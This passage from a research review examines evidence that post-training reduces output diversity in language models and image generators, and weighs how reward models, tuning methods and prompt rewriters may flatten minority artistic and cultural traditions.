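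In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this raised diversity, measured by the mean dissimilarity of embeddings, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for ordinary prompts. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems 1.90 with ordinary prompts and 2.39 with the new ones. Their ratings for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

Much of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, which scored 2.93 without any probabilities. The probabilities seem to have helped more for poems, since a plain list scored only 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple factual questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones if asked for all of them and 87.2% if also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities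 (93.8%) than without them (92.4%).

The method can't restore what the model didn't learn in its first training run. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities, and they count it as a success that these closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A model that matched its training data equally well for poetry would produce a minority tradition about as rarely as it appears in the data, so someone who wants that tradition would still have to ask for it by name.

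Zhang and colleagues also tracked the loss of diversity through the training of Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage. The untuned model's poems had a diversity of 45.4% on the study's scale. With ordinary prompts, this fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference tuning. With the new prompts, it stayed around 30%. Most of the loss with ordinary prompts came before preference tuning, so raters' taste for the familiar can't be the whole explanation.

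### Repetition within and between models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first detailed experiment on these stages, which is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference tuning at the time. RLHF made models better at handling inputs unlike their training data. On a summarisation task, it also made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. On a second task, following instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity.

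Later work compared many finished models instead of stages of one model. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

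The similarity between models matters for minority traditions because it suggests that switching to another company's model may not help. But a similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, though Jiang and colleagues now describe that range as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took answers from 43 of the original study's models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the similarity is therefore real repetition,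 but much of it comes from answering the same request in the same format.

Their count of metaphors is easier to interpret. When asked for a metaphor involving time, the 43 models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers, and a newer group of 15 models did so in 81%. These answers are very concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that most of their paid participants had used a language model.

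They also tested five other prompt wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%, but did not significantly increase the effective number of ideas. Embedding diversity can evidently increase a good deal without many new ideas.

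Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each answer in a large set. Reward models matched these ratings less well for answers on which the raters' tastes differed, even when overall quality was similar. If readers of a minority tradition value things that most raters don't, a single reward score is likely to reflect their preferences poorly.

### Three training routes for one model

Comparing only finished models can't show at which stage of training variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published versions from every stage of three training routes. All three routes start from the same base model, which has had no post-training.

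The Think route begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, all written by two other models. The Instruct route starts from that fine-tuned model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both routes then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model using pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

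Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt for 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They measured the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
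|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more diversity on the Instruct route than on the Think route. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the earlier training data. The two teacher models had already made the Think model's answers so uniform that DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct route's broader data had restored a median of 40% of the diversity lost on the Think route, and DPO then removed much of that.

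Both routes ended with about a third of the original diversity, so the broader data affected when diversity was lost more than how much remained. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the datasets also differed in other ways, such as their subjects and the presence of reasoning steps. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the stage at which diversity is lost varies with the data. Still, most of the loss in the Think results came from imitating examples, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on preference tuning alone.

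Outputs sometimes become less varied only because they contain fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring diversity among correct answers only. In one coding test, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained after this correction. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for following precise instructions. This check isn't possible for stories, which have no correct answers.

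For stories, the Vendi score of 16 outputs fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 on both the Think and Instruct routes. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. The base model's 6.9 is a doubtful target because some of that variety may have come from incoherent stories, just as DALL·E 2's failed pictures of Vienna raised its diversity.

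The Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, but their meanings were more alike. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) reports nearly the reverse, that preference tuning reduces variety in syntax and preserves variety in meaning. The two studies measure different things, since a model can vary its words while repeating its sentence structures. Shypula and colleagues also focused on good-quality outputs, which removes the extra variety that the base model gets from its mistakes.

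Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone. Their evidence is that stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered did not restore diversity, but this rules out only one remedy. Zhang and colleagues' results for Tulu 3 show that a different prompt can recover a good part of the variety.

### Theme, emotion and style in fiction

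Embedding distances show that stories have become more alike, but not how. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined theme, emotion and style separately. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, had four versions of a larger Olmo model write continuations, and compared these with the original continuations. The versions were the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

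For theme, the researchers measured how far the meaning moved from each sentence to the next, and how much these steps varied in size within a story. Human writers in *The New Yorker* mixed small steps with sudden jumps. Compared with their stories, step size varied 8% less in the base model, 15% less after supervised fine-tuning and 22% less after DPO, with no change after that. The tuned model's average step was slightly longer than the human writers', so it moved between subjects at a normal pace but more evenly.

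For emotion, a classifier labelled each sentence. The results for continuations of *New Yorker* stories were:

| Share of sentences | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the final model ended up further from human writing than the base model on each of these measures. For conflict, the base model was 27 points too high and the final model 12.5 points too low. The final model was also closer for surprise and curiosity, and the two were equally far off for neutral sentences. Post-training overshot the human level, but it started from a model that was far more melodramatic than human writing.

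In other model families, post-training hardly overshot the human level. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41% of sentences in the real *New Yorker* stories. Post-training reduced their share from 68% to 39% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 68% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models ended much closer to the human writers than they began, so a reduction is not always "flattening".

The results for style are the most relevant to artistic traditions. Among human writers, the *New Yorker* stories differed clearly in style from the other two groups. On a standard measure of how far two sets of embeddings differ, the largest distance between any two groups was 0.61 for the human writers and 0.01 for the final model's continuations. The differences in emotion also shrank, from a range of 18 percentage points to 3. The model was given the opening of each story, sometimes 90% of the text, and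 still continued all three kinds in nearly the same style.

This is a loss of separability, and the shared style was closer to the workshop and website stories than to *The New Yorker*, which lost the most. But Li and colleagues compare human writing with the final model here, so these figures don't show how much of the convergence was already in the base model. The encoder may also miss differences between the continuations that a reader would notice.

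*The New Yorker* is also a strange stand-in for a minority tradition. Its stories are a small part of what people write, but they are prestigious, widely discussed and in English. Li and colleagues did not test poetry or any tradition outside English. A model that can't keep up the style of a famous magazine seems unlikely to do better with a translated Bengali folk tale, but this is a guess.

### Models that are too varied

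The central argument of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) is that a model's style can vary either too much or too little compared with human writing. The Olmo base model's style varied about six times as much across stories as human writing did, while the final model's varied about half as much as human writing.

The measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Its reciprocal is the Hill number of order 2. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model's answers are too repetitive and below 1 when they are too varied.

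They tested four small post-trained models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to 1. They then had the models solve programming problems, and measured how similar the programs were in structure instead of counting exact matches. Both Gemma models were more repetitive than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so post-training had not made every model too uniform on every task.

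Skobelev and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples from a survey, every model's median ratio came within 10% of 1. On the programming problems, ratios above and below 1 both moved toward it. They also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's, so a model that fits the human answers closely enough must have about the same diversity.

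This is encouraging because it means fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. But the result does not show the same for preference tuning, which optimizes for a reward instead of imitating a population. It also required a lot of data. With too few examples, the one model that had started near the human level got worse, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22. A model fine-tuned on a tradition with only a few dozen surviving texts could have the same problem.

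A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right content, either. If people choose two styles 90% and 10% of the time and a model reverses those shares, the collision probabilities are identical. Because order 2 gives rare styles little weight, losing a style that makes up 1% of outputs would raise the ratio only to about 1.02, which would look well calibrated. The proof covers these cases only when the model's whole distribution is close to the human one, which a good ratio alone doesn't show.

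### Which traditions lose the most

These experiments give strong evidence that post-training often reduces variety, and good evidence that the size of the reduction depends on the data, the task and the model. They give very little evidence about how the loss is divided between traditions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect a narrowing but can't tell which perspectives were lost.

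A pooled diversity score can't distinguish the loss of a minority tradition from a narrowing of the majority style. In the earlier example, the majority style has 90% of the outputs and an internal Vendi score of 20, while the minority tradition has 10% and a score of 8. The pooled score is about 25. If the minority tradition vanishes, the pooled score falls to 20. It also falls to 20 if the minority tradition is unchanged and the majority style's score drops from 20 to about 15. A study of general diversity would report the same 21% loss in both cases.

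Under the formula for preference tuning, minority traditions may lose more than majority ones, because raters who know a tradition poorly may score it lower. Errors in the TALES study, such as "rangoli" for the Bengali alpana, are consistent with this, but the study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether post-training made them use the common term more often.

The Olmo versions would allow a direct test. Researchers could take the openings of equal numbers of works from minority and majority traditions and have the model from each stage continue them, as Li and colleagues did. Continuing a text suits the base model, which may not follow an instruction to write in a named tradition. People who know each tradition would then judge, without being told the stage, which tradition each continuation belongs to and how well it follows the conventions. If continuations of the minority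 works became less faithful to their traditions after DPO while those of the majority works did not, preference tuning would be a likely cause. If both declined equally, the problem would not be specific to minority traditions. Image generators would need a different test, since their reward models judge pictures.

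## Preference tuning in image generators

Preference tuning works much the same way in image generators as in language models, but the raters compare pictures instead of text. The reward model scores both how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. If looks carry more weight, tuning can favor attractive pictures that follow the requested tradition less closely.

### From pairs of pictures to a reward

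*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an image reward model of the same name. Annotators saw two images for the same prompt and picked one. A vision-language model scores each image, given its prompt, and training adjusts the scores to predict the annotators' choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. The model also estimates how uncertain each score is, so that doubtful choices distort the training less. According to the paper's supplement, the guidelines asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well the image matched the text.

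Flow-GRPO, a common tuning method, uses such a score to adjust the generator. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, often 24, with some randomness at each denoising step. Each picture then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the denoising steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

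As with text, an average score doesn't reward variety. If softly lit portraits score a little higher than harshly lit ones, the average is highest when every portrait is softly lit. The same goes for faces, layouts and painting styles. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small gaps. If half the pictures in a group are glossy and score 10.1, and the other half are matte and score 10.0, the glossy ones get an advantage of +1 and the matte ones −1, the same as if the gap were five points. In practice, other differences between the pictures dilute this effect.

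Naming a tradition in the prompt should offer some protection against flattening, because a picture in the wrong style matches the prompt less well. But this works only if the reward model detects the mismatch and penalises it more than it rewards a glossy finish. Several reward models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which may not be able to distinguish a Kurpie cut-out from a Łowicz one.

Even a reward model that recognised Kurpie cut-outs could reward them only when the generator produced them. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, point out that a group of *G* pictures contains no successes with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the generator's success rate. If that rate were 1%, no correct cut-out would appear in 79% of groups of 24. The generator would learn nothing from those groups about getting the tradition right, but it could still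 learn to make its pictures glossier.

Tuning may reduce the variety of a generator's pictures even without a reward for beauty. Zhang and Liu studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after tuning with a reward for drawing the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. They argue that variety among pictures for the same prompt should fall wherever the success rate rises, because training changes the path from noise to image so that many different starting noises lead to nearly the same picture. In one of their examples, a version tuned without the KL penalty drew the requested purple bear in a single pale style. Tuning with the penalty improved accuracy, raising the share of pictures with objects in the requested positions from 16% to 94%.

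### Preference Mode Collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how rewards for human preference narrow a generator's output, an effect they call Preference Mode Collapse. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for identity, style, layout and tone. The prompts specify the desired variety. One, for example, is for a Rococo painting of a silver fire hydrant by a sidewalk. A generator that produces similar pictures for many such prompts is failing to follow part of the request.

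Each part of the benchmark has its own measure:

- For identity, a face-recognition encoder computes the average similarity between generated faces, so a lower score means more variety.
- For style, an encoder finds the closest real painting in WikiArt to each generated image. The researchers estimate how many different paintings an unlimited number of images would reach, and divide by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generator covers as much ground as the real works.
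- For layout, a detector draws boxes around the objects in pictures from the same prompt, and the score is one minus the average overlap.
- For tone, the score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 [dev] with four methods, using an older reward model, HPS-v2.1. D²-Align is their own method:

| Method | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
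|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the reward most, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by 75%. When 20 people judged in a blind comparison which model best delivered the requested variety of styles, they picked Flow-GRPO 8.6% of the time, the untuned model 18.2% and D²-Align 37.3%.

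The choice of reward also affects diversity. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's measure of how well the image matched the prompt to the reward, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133, but DanceGRPO's fell from 0.130 to 0.108. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that every reward it tested reduced diversity. Diversity fell fastest with PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between images, and slowest with a vision-language model that mainly checked whether the image matched the prompt.

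This is strong evidence that tuning can narrow a generator's range of styles, but weaker evidence about minority traditions. Style coverage pools 27 WikiArt styles, most of them Western, so it can't show whether Ukiyo-e lost more than Baroque. It also doesn't account for which style the prompt requested, so a generator that swapped Ukiyo-e and Baroque could keep the same score. The untuned model's coverage was only 0.179, so most of the gap between generated and real paintings existed before this round of tuning.

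### Correcting the reward's direction

HPS-v2.1 compares an image's embedding with its prompt's embedding, and tends to give high scores to smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned list of numbers, *b*, that shifts the prompt's embedding, *e*. The method first rescales *e* + *b* and *e* − *b* to a standard length, giving *e*₊ and *e*₋, and then computes

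corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋)

Without the rescaling, this would be *e* + 2*b*. The first stage adjusts *b* over 3,000 training steps while the generator stays fixed. The second holds *b* fixed and tunes the generator for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

Chen and colleagues say that the correction removes the reward model's bias, but the training objective includes no measure of gloss or variety. Training sets *b* to raise the scores of pictures the untuned generator already makes. The corrected reward thus plausibly includes a bonus for resembling the original outputs, which would restrain the tuning much as a KL penalty does.

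The method also trained for far fewer steps than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which had 300 each, although the amount of work per step differs between methods. A fairer test added the learned *b* to DanceGRPO and kept the rest of its training the same. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, but the HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, close to the untuned model's 0.310. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from optimizing the original reward less, but this can't explain all of it, since coverage ended above the untuned model's 0.179.

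*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a tuning method that limits some directions of change more tightly than others. The method kept more variety than standard DPO, and the gap widened as training went on.

### Requests for unconventional pictures

Artists sometimes want a picture that most raters would mark down. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested how image generators respond to requests for such pictures. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four features that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Each generator made a picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one, and the researchers used HPSv3 to score both against the original caption.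 If a generator follows the rewritten caption, the second picture should score much lower than the first.

The score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1 [dev] but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version tuned further with HPS-v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, a language model rated DanceFlux's second picture as no better a fit for the unconventional request than the first. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score fell by 5.2 points, compared with 2.8 for a version tuned on PickScore and 4.9 for one tuned to draw the right objects.

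The pattern did not hold for the PickScore version, which produced prettier pictures than its base model but did not have a significantly lower success rate. Playground 2.5, an aesthetically tuned relative of Stable Diffusion XL, had a slightly larger drop in score than Stable Diffusion XL.

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, by giving each one the rewritten prompt and both pictures and checking whether it scored the better-fitting picture higher. HPSv3 did so only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, and HPS-v2.1 57%. The figure was 91% for CLIP and 97% for BLIP, a similar encoder. Neither encoder had preference training, so the prompts were evidently not too difficult. But PickScore, at 85%, did as well as GPT-5, so the criticism applies to some reward models much more than others.

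HPSv3 also misjudged expressions of emotion. When the prompt called for an angry face, it scored the angry version of a picture above the happy one only 19% of the time. That could matter for traditions that depend on fierce expressions, such as Tibetan paintings of wrathful deities, but Guo and colleagues did not test any. Asking for a minority style is also different from asking for an ugly image. The two overlap most in conventions such as hieratic scale, which makes important figures larger. Guo and colleagues list it among the features that a general aesthetic may suppress.

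Real art also scored poorly. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical high-scoring generated images get roughly 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a research collection, averaged 5.86. That average would rank below nine of the 11 generators on Ma and colleagues' own benchmark, and above only Stable Diffusion 3 (5.31) and Stable Diffusion 2.0 (−0.24). The comparison is rough because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts.

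*The Scream* is among the most famous paintings in Europe, so its low score is not evidence of a bias against non-Western art. A simpler explanation is that Ma and colleagues used real images, most of them photographs, to represent the top of the quality range. HPSv3 may therefore penalise many kinds of painting, whether or not they belong to a minority tradition.

### How HPSv3's annotation treats disagreement

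Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of pictures, with an agreement rate of 80%. To join the project, annotators had to match the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. On a single attempt, someone who agrees with the accepted answers 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 70% of the time has a 24% chance. The test therefore removes careful annotators whose taste differs from the accepted answers, as well as careless ones.

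Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with a confidence above 95%. In one printed example, eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 0.98, so the score is not simply the share who agreed. If a pair needed at least eight votes out of nine, it would pass 93% of the time when 95% of annotators in general would choose the same picture, but only 12% of the time when 65% would. Guo and colleagues object that this filter discards the disagreement in which unconventional taste would show up.

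For a minority tradition, the pairs that pass the filter may do more harm. One annotator in nine might know Kurpie papercutting and choose the accurate cut-out, while the other eight choose a glossier one with the wrong colours. The pair could pass the filter, and the reward model would learn to score the inaccurate picture clearly higher.

Guo and colleagues describe the filter as covering all of HPSv3's training data, but it applied to at most 652,000 of 1.52 million pairs. The rest came from older datasets and the choices of Midjourney users. Removing the filter would therefore change less than their criticism suggests, and would not bring in more people who know the tradition.

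### An audit of edited photographs

Reward models can push generated images of Black people toward looking white. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with generated images of people from different groups and prompts that did not mention race. They repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier then labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white. The experiment did not change the generators' weights, so it shows the direction in which the reward pushes images, but not how much tuning would change a generator's output.

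*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* offers a different explanation for some apparent biases. The audit used seven versions of each of 210 real photographs of faces, differing only in skin lightness. PickScore and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scored the original photograph at or near the top, and both lighter and darker versions lower. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores about as much. These two scorers therefore seem to penalise departures from the original picture (a loss of "fidelity", in the paper's terms) rather than a particular skin tone.

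The other two scorers did not show this pattern clearly. HPSv2's scores barely changed, and ImageReward's response was too weak to interpret. Even PickScore scored strongly blurred photographs higher than the originals. The audit's author does not claim to refute Abdel Magid and colleagues, and the audit does not do so, because race involves much more than skin lightness.

The audit provides little evidence about artistic style because it used no artworks. It compared each picture with edited copies of itself, but detecting a bias between traditions requires comparing scores across different pictures. An untouched Mughal miniature could score higher than every altered copy and still score far below an untouched photograph. Tuning a generator on those scores would then reward it for abandoning the miniature's style, even though the scorer favours unaltered originals.

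The audit gives researchers another reason to include harmless edits when they test a scorer, as proposed earlier for the Kurpie fakes. It also shows why they need real works. The LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin in AI-generated faces, but in real photographs the effect was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how one generator renders named minority traditions before and after tuning, using raters who know those traditions. Much of the material for such a study already exists, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is available in its original form, in a version tuned on PickScore, and in a version tuned to draw the right objects. Including the last version would help separate the effect of rewarding attractive pictures from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

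Researchers could give all three versions the same prompts, starting noise and guidance, for several minority traditions and several majority styles. Experts who did not know which version made each picture would rate its fidelity and sort the pictures by tradition. The researchers would also compare how much the generated pictures vary within each tradition with how much real works do.

The main question, as in the test proposed for the Olmo models, is whether the minority traditions lose more fidelity than the majority styles. If average fidelity fell from 3.0 to 2.2 for the minority traditions and from 4.0 to 3.8 for the majority styles, tuning would have lowered the minority traditions' score by 0.6 points more. The experiment would need to use traditions that the original model sometimes draws correctly. If the model always fails at Kurpie cut-outs, tuning can't lower its score much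 and would wrongly appear harmless.

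## Prompt rewriting and the language of the prompt

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it longer, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style", although the user hadn't mentioned style.

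An audit of only the finished pictures can't show which of the two models caused a bias. ChatGPT's dot painting for the Ngunnawal could have come from an image model that links "Aboriginal" with dots, or from a language model that added dots to the prompt. Better training images might fix the first problem but not the second.

A rewriter can also exaggerate a style before the image model runs. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* gives two rewrites of a request for a raccoon in formal clothes, painted in the style of Van Gogh. One includes "thick, swirling brushstrokes" and the other a background that is "a swirl of blues, greens, and yellows". Both rewrites contain the caricature of Van Gogh described in the first section. Two examples from a manual can't show how common this is.

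### Why developers rewrite prompts

Rewriting helps with short or vague prompts. *i1* (2026), which describes an open image model, reports that training on long captions makes a model stronger overall but leaves it handling short prompts badly. A rewriter fixes this by making short prompts more like the training captions. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) trained a rewriter with a reward model that checks 24 aspects of how well an image matches its prompt, and this improved the match without changing the image model.

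A prompt rewriter could particularly help minority traditions. If an image model has never learned the name "Kurpie", a language model that has learned about the tradition could rewrite the prompt to describe a symmetrical cut-out in a single colour of paper. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) uses a language model this way, repeatedly refining prompts for things that image models often get wrong, such as the hangari, a Korean earthenware jar. The method depends on what the language model has learned and whether it applies that knowledge. The models in the TALES study had often learned the right local term but wrote a better-known one.

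People who know what image they want may do better without automatic prompt rewriting. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. DALL-E 3 users came closer than DALL-E 2 users, but hidden rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of that gain. The targets were photographs and commercial graphics, but an artist who wants a particular regional form has a similar problem.

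### An audit of rewritten prompts

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited the prompt rewriters in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English without naming a country, and in 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The prompts cover 14 subjects, including housing, work and religion, but not art.

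GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter turned "a lawyer in Finland", submitted in Finnish, into a request for a "stylized illustration" of a lawyer with a briefcase. It added a Nordic street, snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif, and ended with "Bright, clean lighting, modern digital art style, high detail, no text". The snow and the flag mark the country, though the briefcase is generic to lawyers. The rewriter also chose a medium and a style, which the user had not specified.

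The study's first measure, markedness, compares the rewritten prompt for a country with the rewritten prompt for the same situation without one. If *e*₀ and *e*꜀ are the embeddings of the two texts,

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e꜀)

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47. The rewriters' default is therefore closest to their version of the United States, which matches what Seo and colleagues found in finished images.

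Some of the difference may come from translation, because the language changed along with the country. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 53% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, and Urman and colleagues used machine translation to put them into English. One of the ten most distinctive "English" words for Finland was "henkil", a fragment of the Finnish word for "person". But translation can't explain all of the difference, since Germany was the third least marked.

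The second measure, which they call cultural flattening, is about the words the rewriter adds. A word scores highly if the rewriter adds it often for one country and rarely for others. The measure averages two numbers:

- Prevalence is the share of the different added words that score above a fixed threshold.
- Spread is the share of prompts that gain at least one of the country's ten highest-scoring words.

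Switzerland and Finland were the most flattened, with scores of about 0.5. For these countries, prevalence was only 15% to 22%, but spread was 77% to 96%. Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriters put a small set of words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" into nearly every prompt.

Spread can be high even if no single word appears in most prompts. If each of ten words appeared independently in a fifth of the prompts, 89% of prompts would contain at least one. The researchers say that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, and that they chose the arithmetic mean to penalise an imbalance between the two. The geometric mean does that, not the arithmetic mean. A country with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 has an arithmetic mean of 0.54, above a country with 0.50 on both, but a geometric mean of 0.40. Switzerland's and Finland's places at the top therefore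 depend on the choice of average.

In the third step, the researchers read each country's 20 most distinctive words and judged whether they were stereotypes. These lists are the most convincing part of the audit. Even though the prompts were about ordinary subjects, the list for Egypt included pyramids and sphinxes, and the list for Mexico included sombreros, mariachi and cactus. One request for "a person doing sports in Egypt" became a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

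Several of the added words name crafts. All three rewriters often added papel picado, Mexican cut-paper decoration, to prompts for Mexico. For India, GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter often added "rangoli". The same widely known term replaced the Bengali "alpana" in a story in the TALES study. The rewriters make these crafts more visible, but use them as signs of a country.

Neither score would detect assimilation. If a rewriter wrote almost the same text for a country as for the no-country default, that country's markedness would be near zero and it would have few distinctive words. The audit is much better at detecting caricature than drift toward a majority style.

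### Testing the rewriter's effect on images

To find out whether the rewritten text changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two image models without a rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 [dev]. They used only English prompts, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions. These are some of the words that became significantly more common:

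| Word | Country | Image model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| union (as in Union Jack) | United Kingdom | FLUX.2 [dev] | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| union | United Kingdom | SDXL Lightning | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| desert | Australia | FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| desert | Australia | SDXL Lightning | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| kurta | India | FLUX.2 [dev] | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| suburban | United States | FLUX.2 [dev] | 1.8% | 12.9% |

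This is strong evidence that the rewriter adds national symbols to pictures, because the image model and the underlying request were the same in both conditions.

The test doesn't show that rewriting affects non-Western countries more. The researchers also measured how far the descriptions for each country were from those for no country. With FLUX.2 [dev], rewriting increased this distance most for the United States (a median of 0.084) and least for India (0.033). With SDXL Lightning, the change for India was not significant. Some of the increase may be unrelated to culture, since two prompts rewritten separately will differ in incidental details. Rewriting each no-country prompt twice and comparing the pictures would show how large this effect is.

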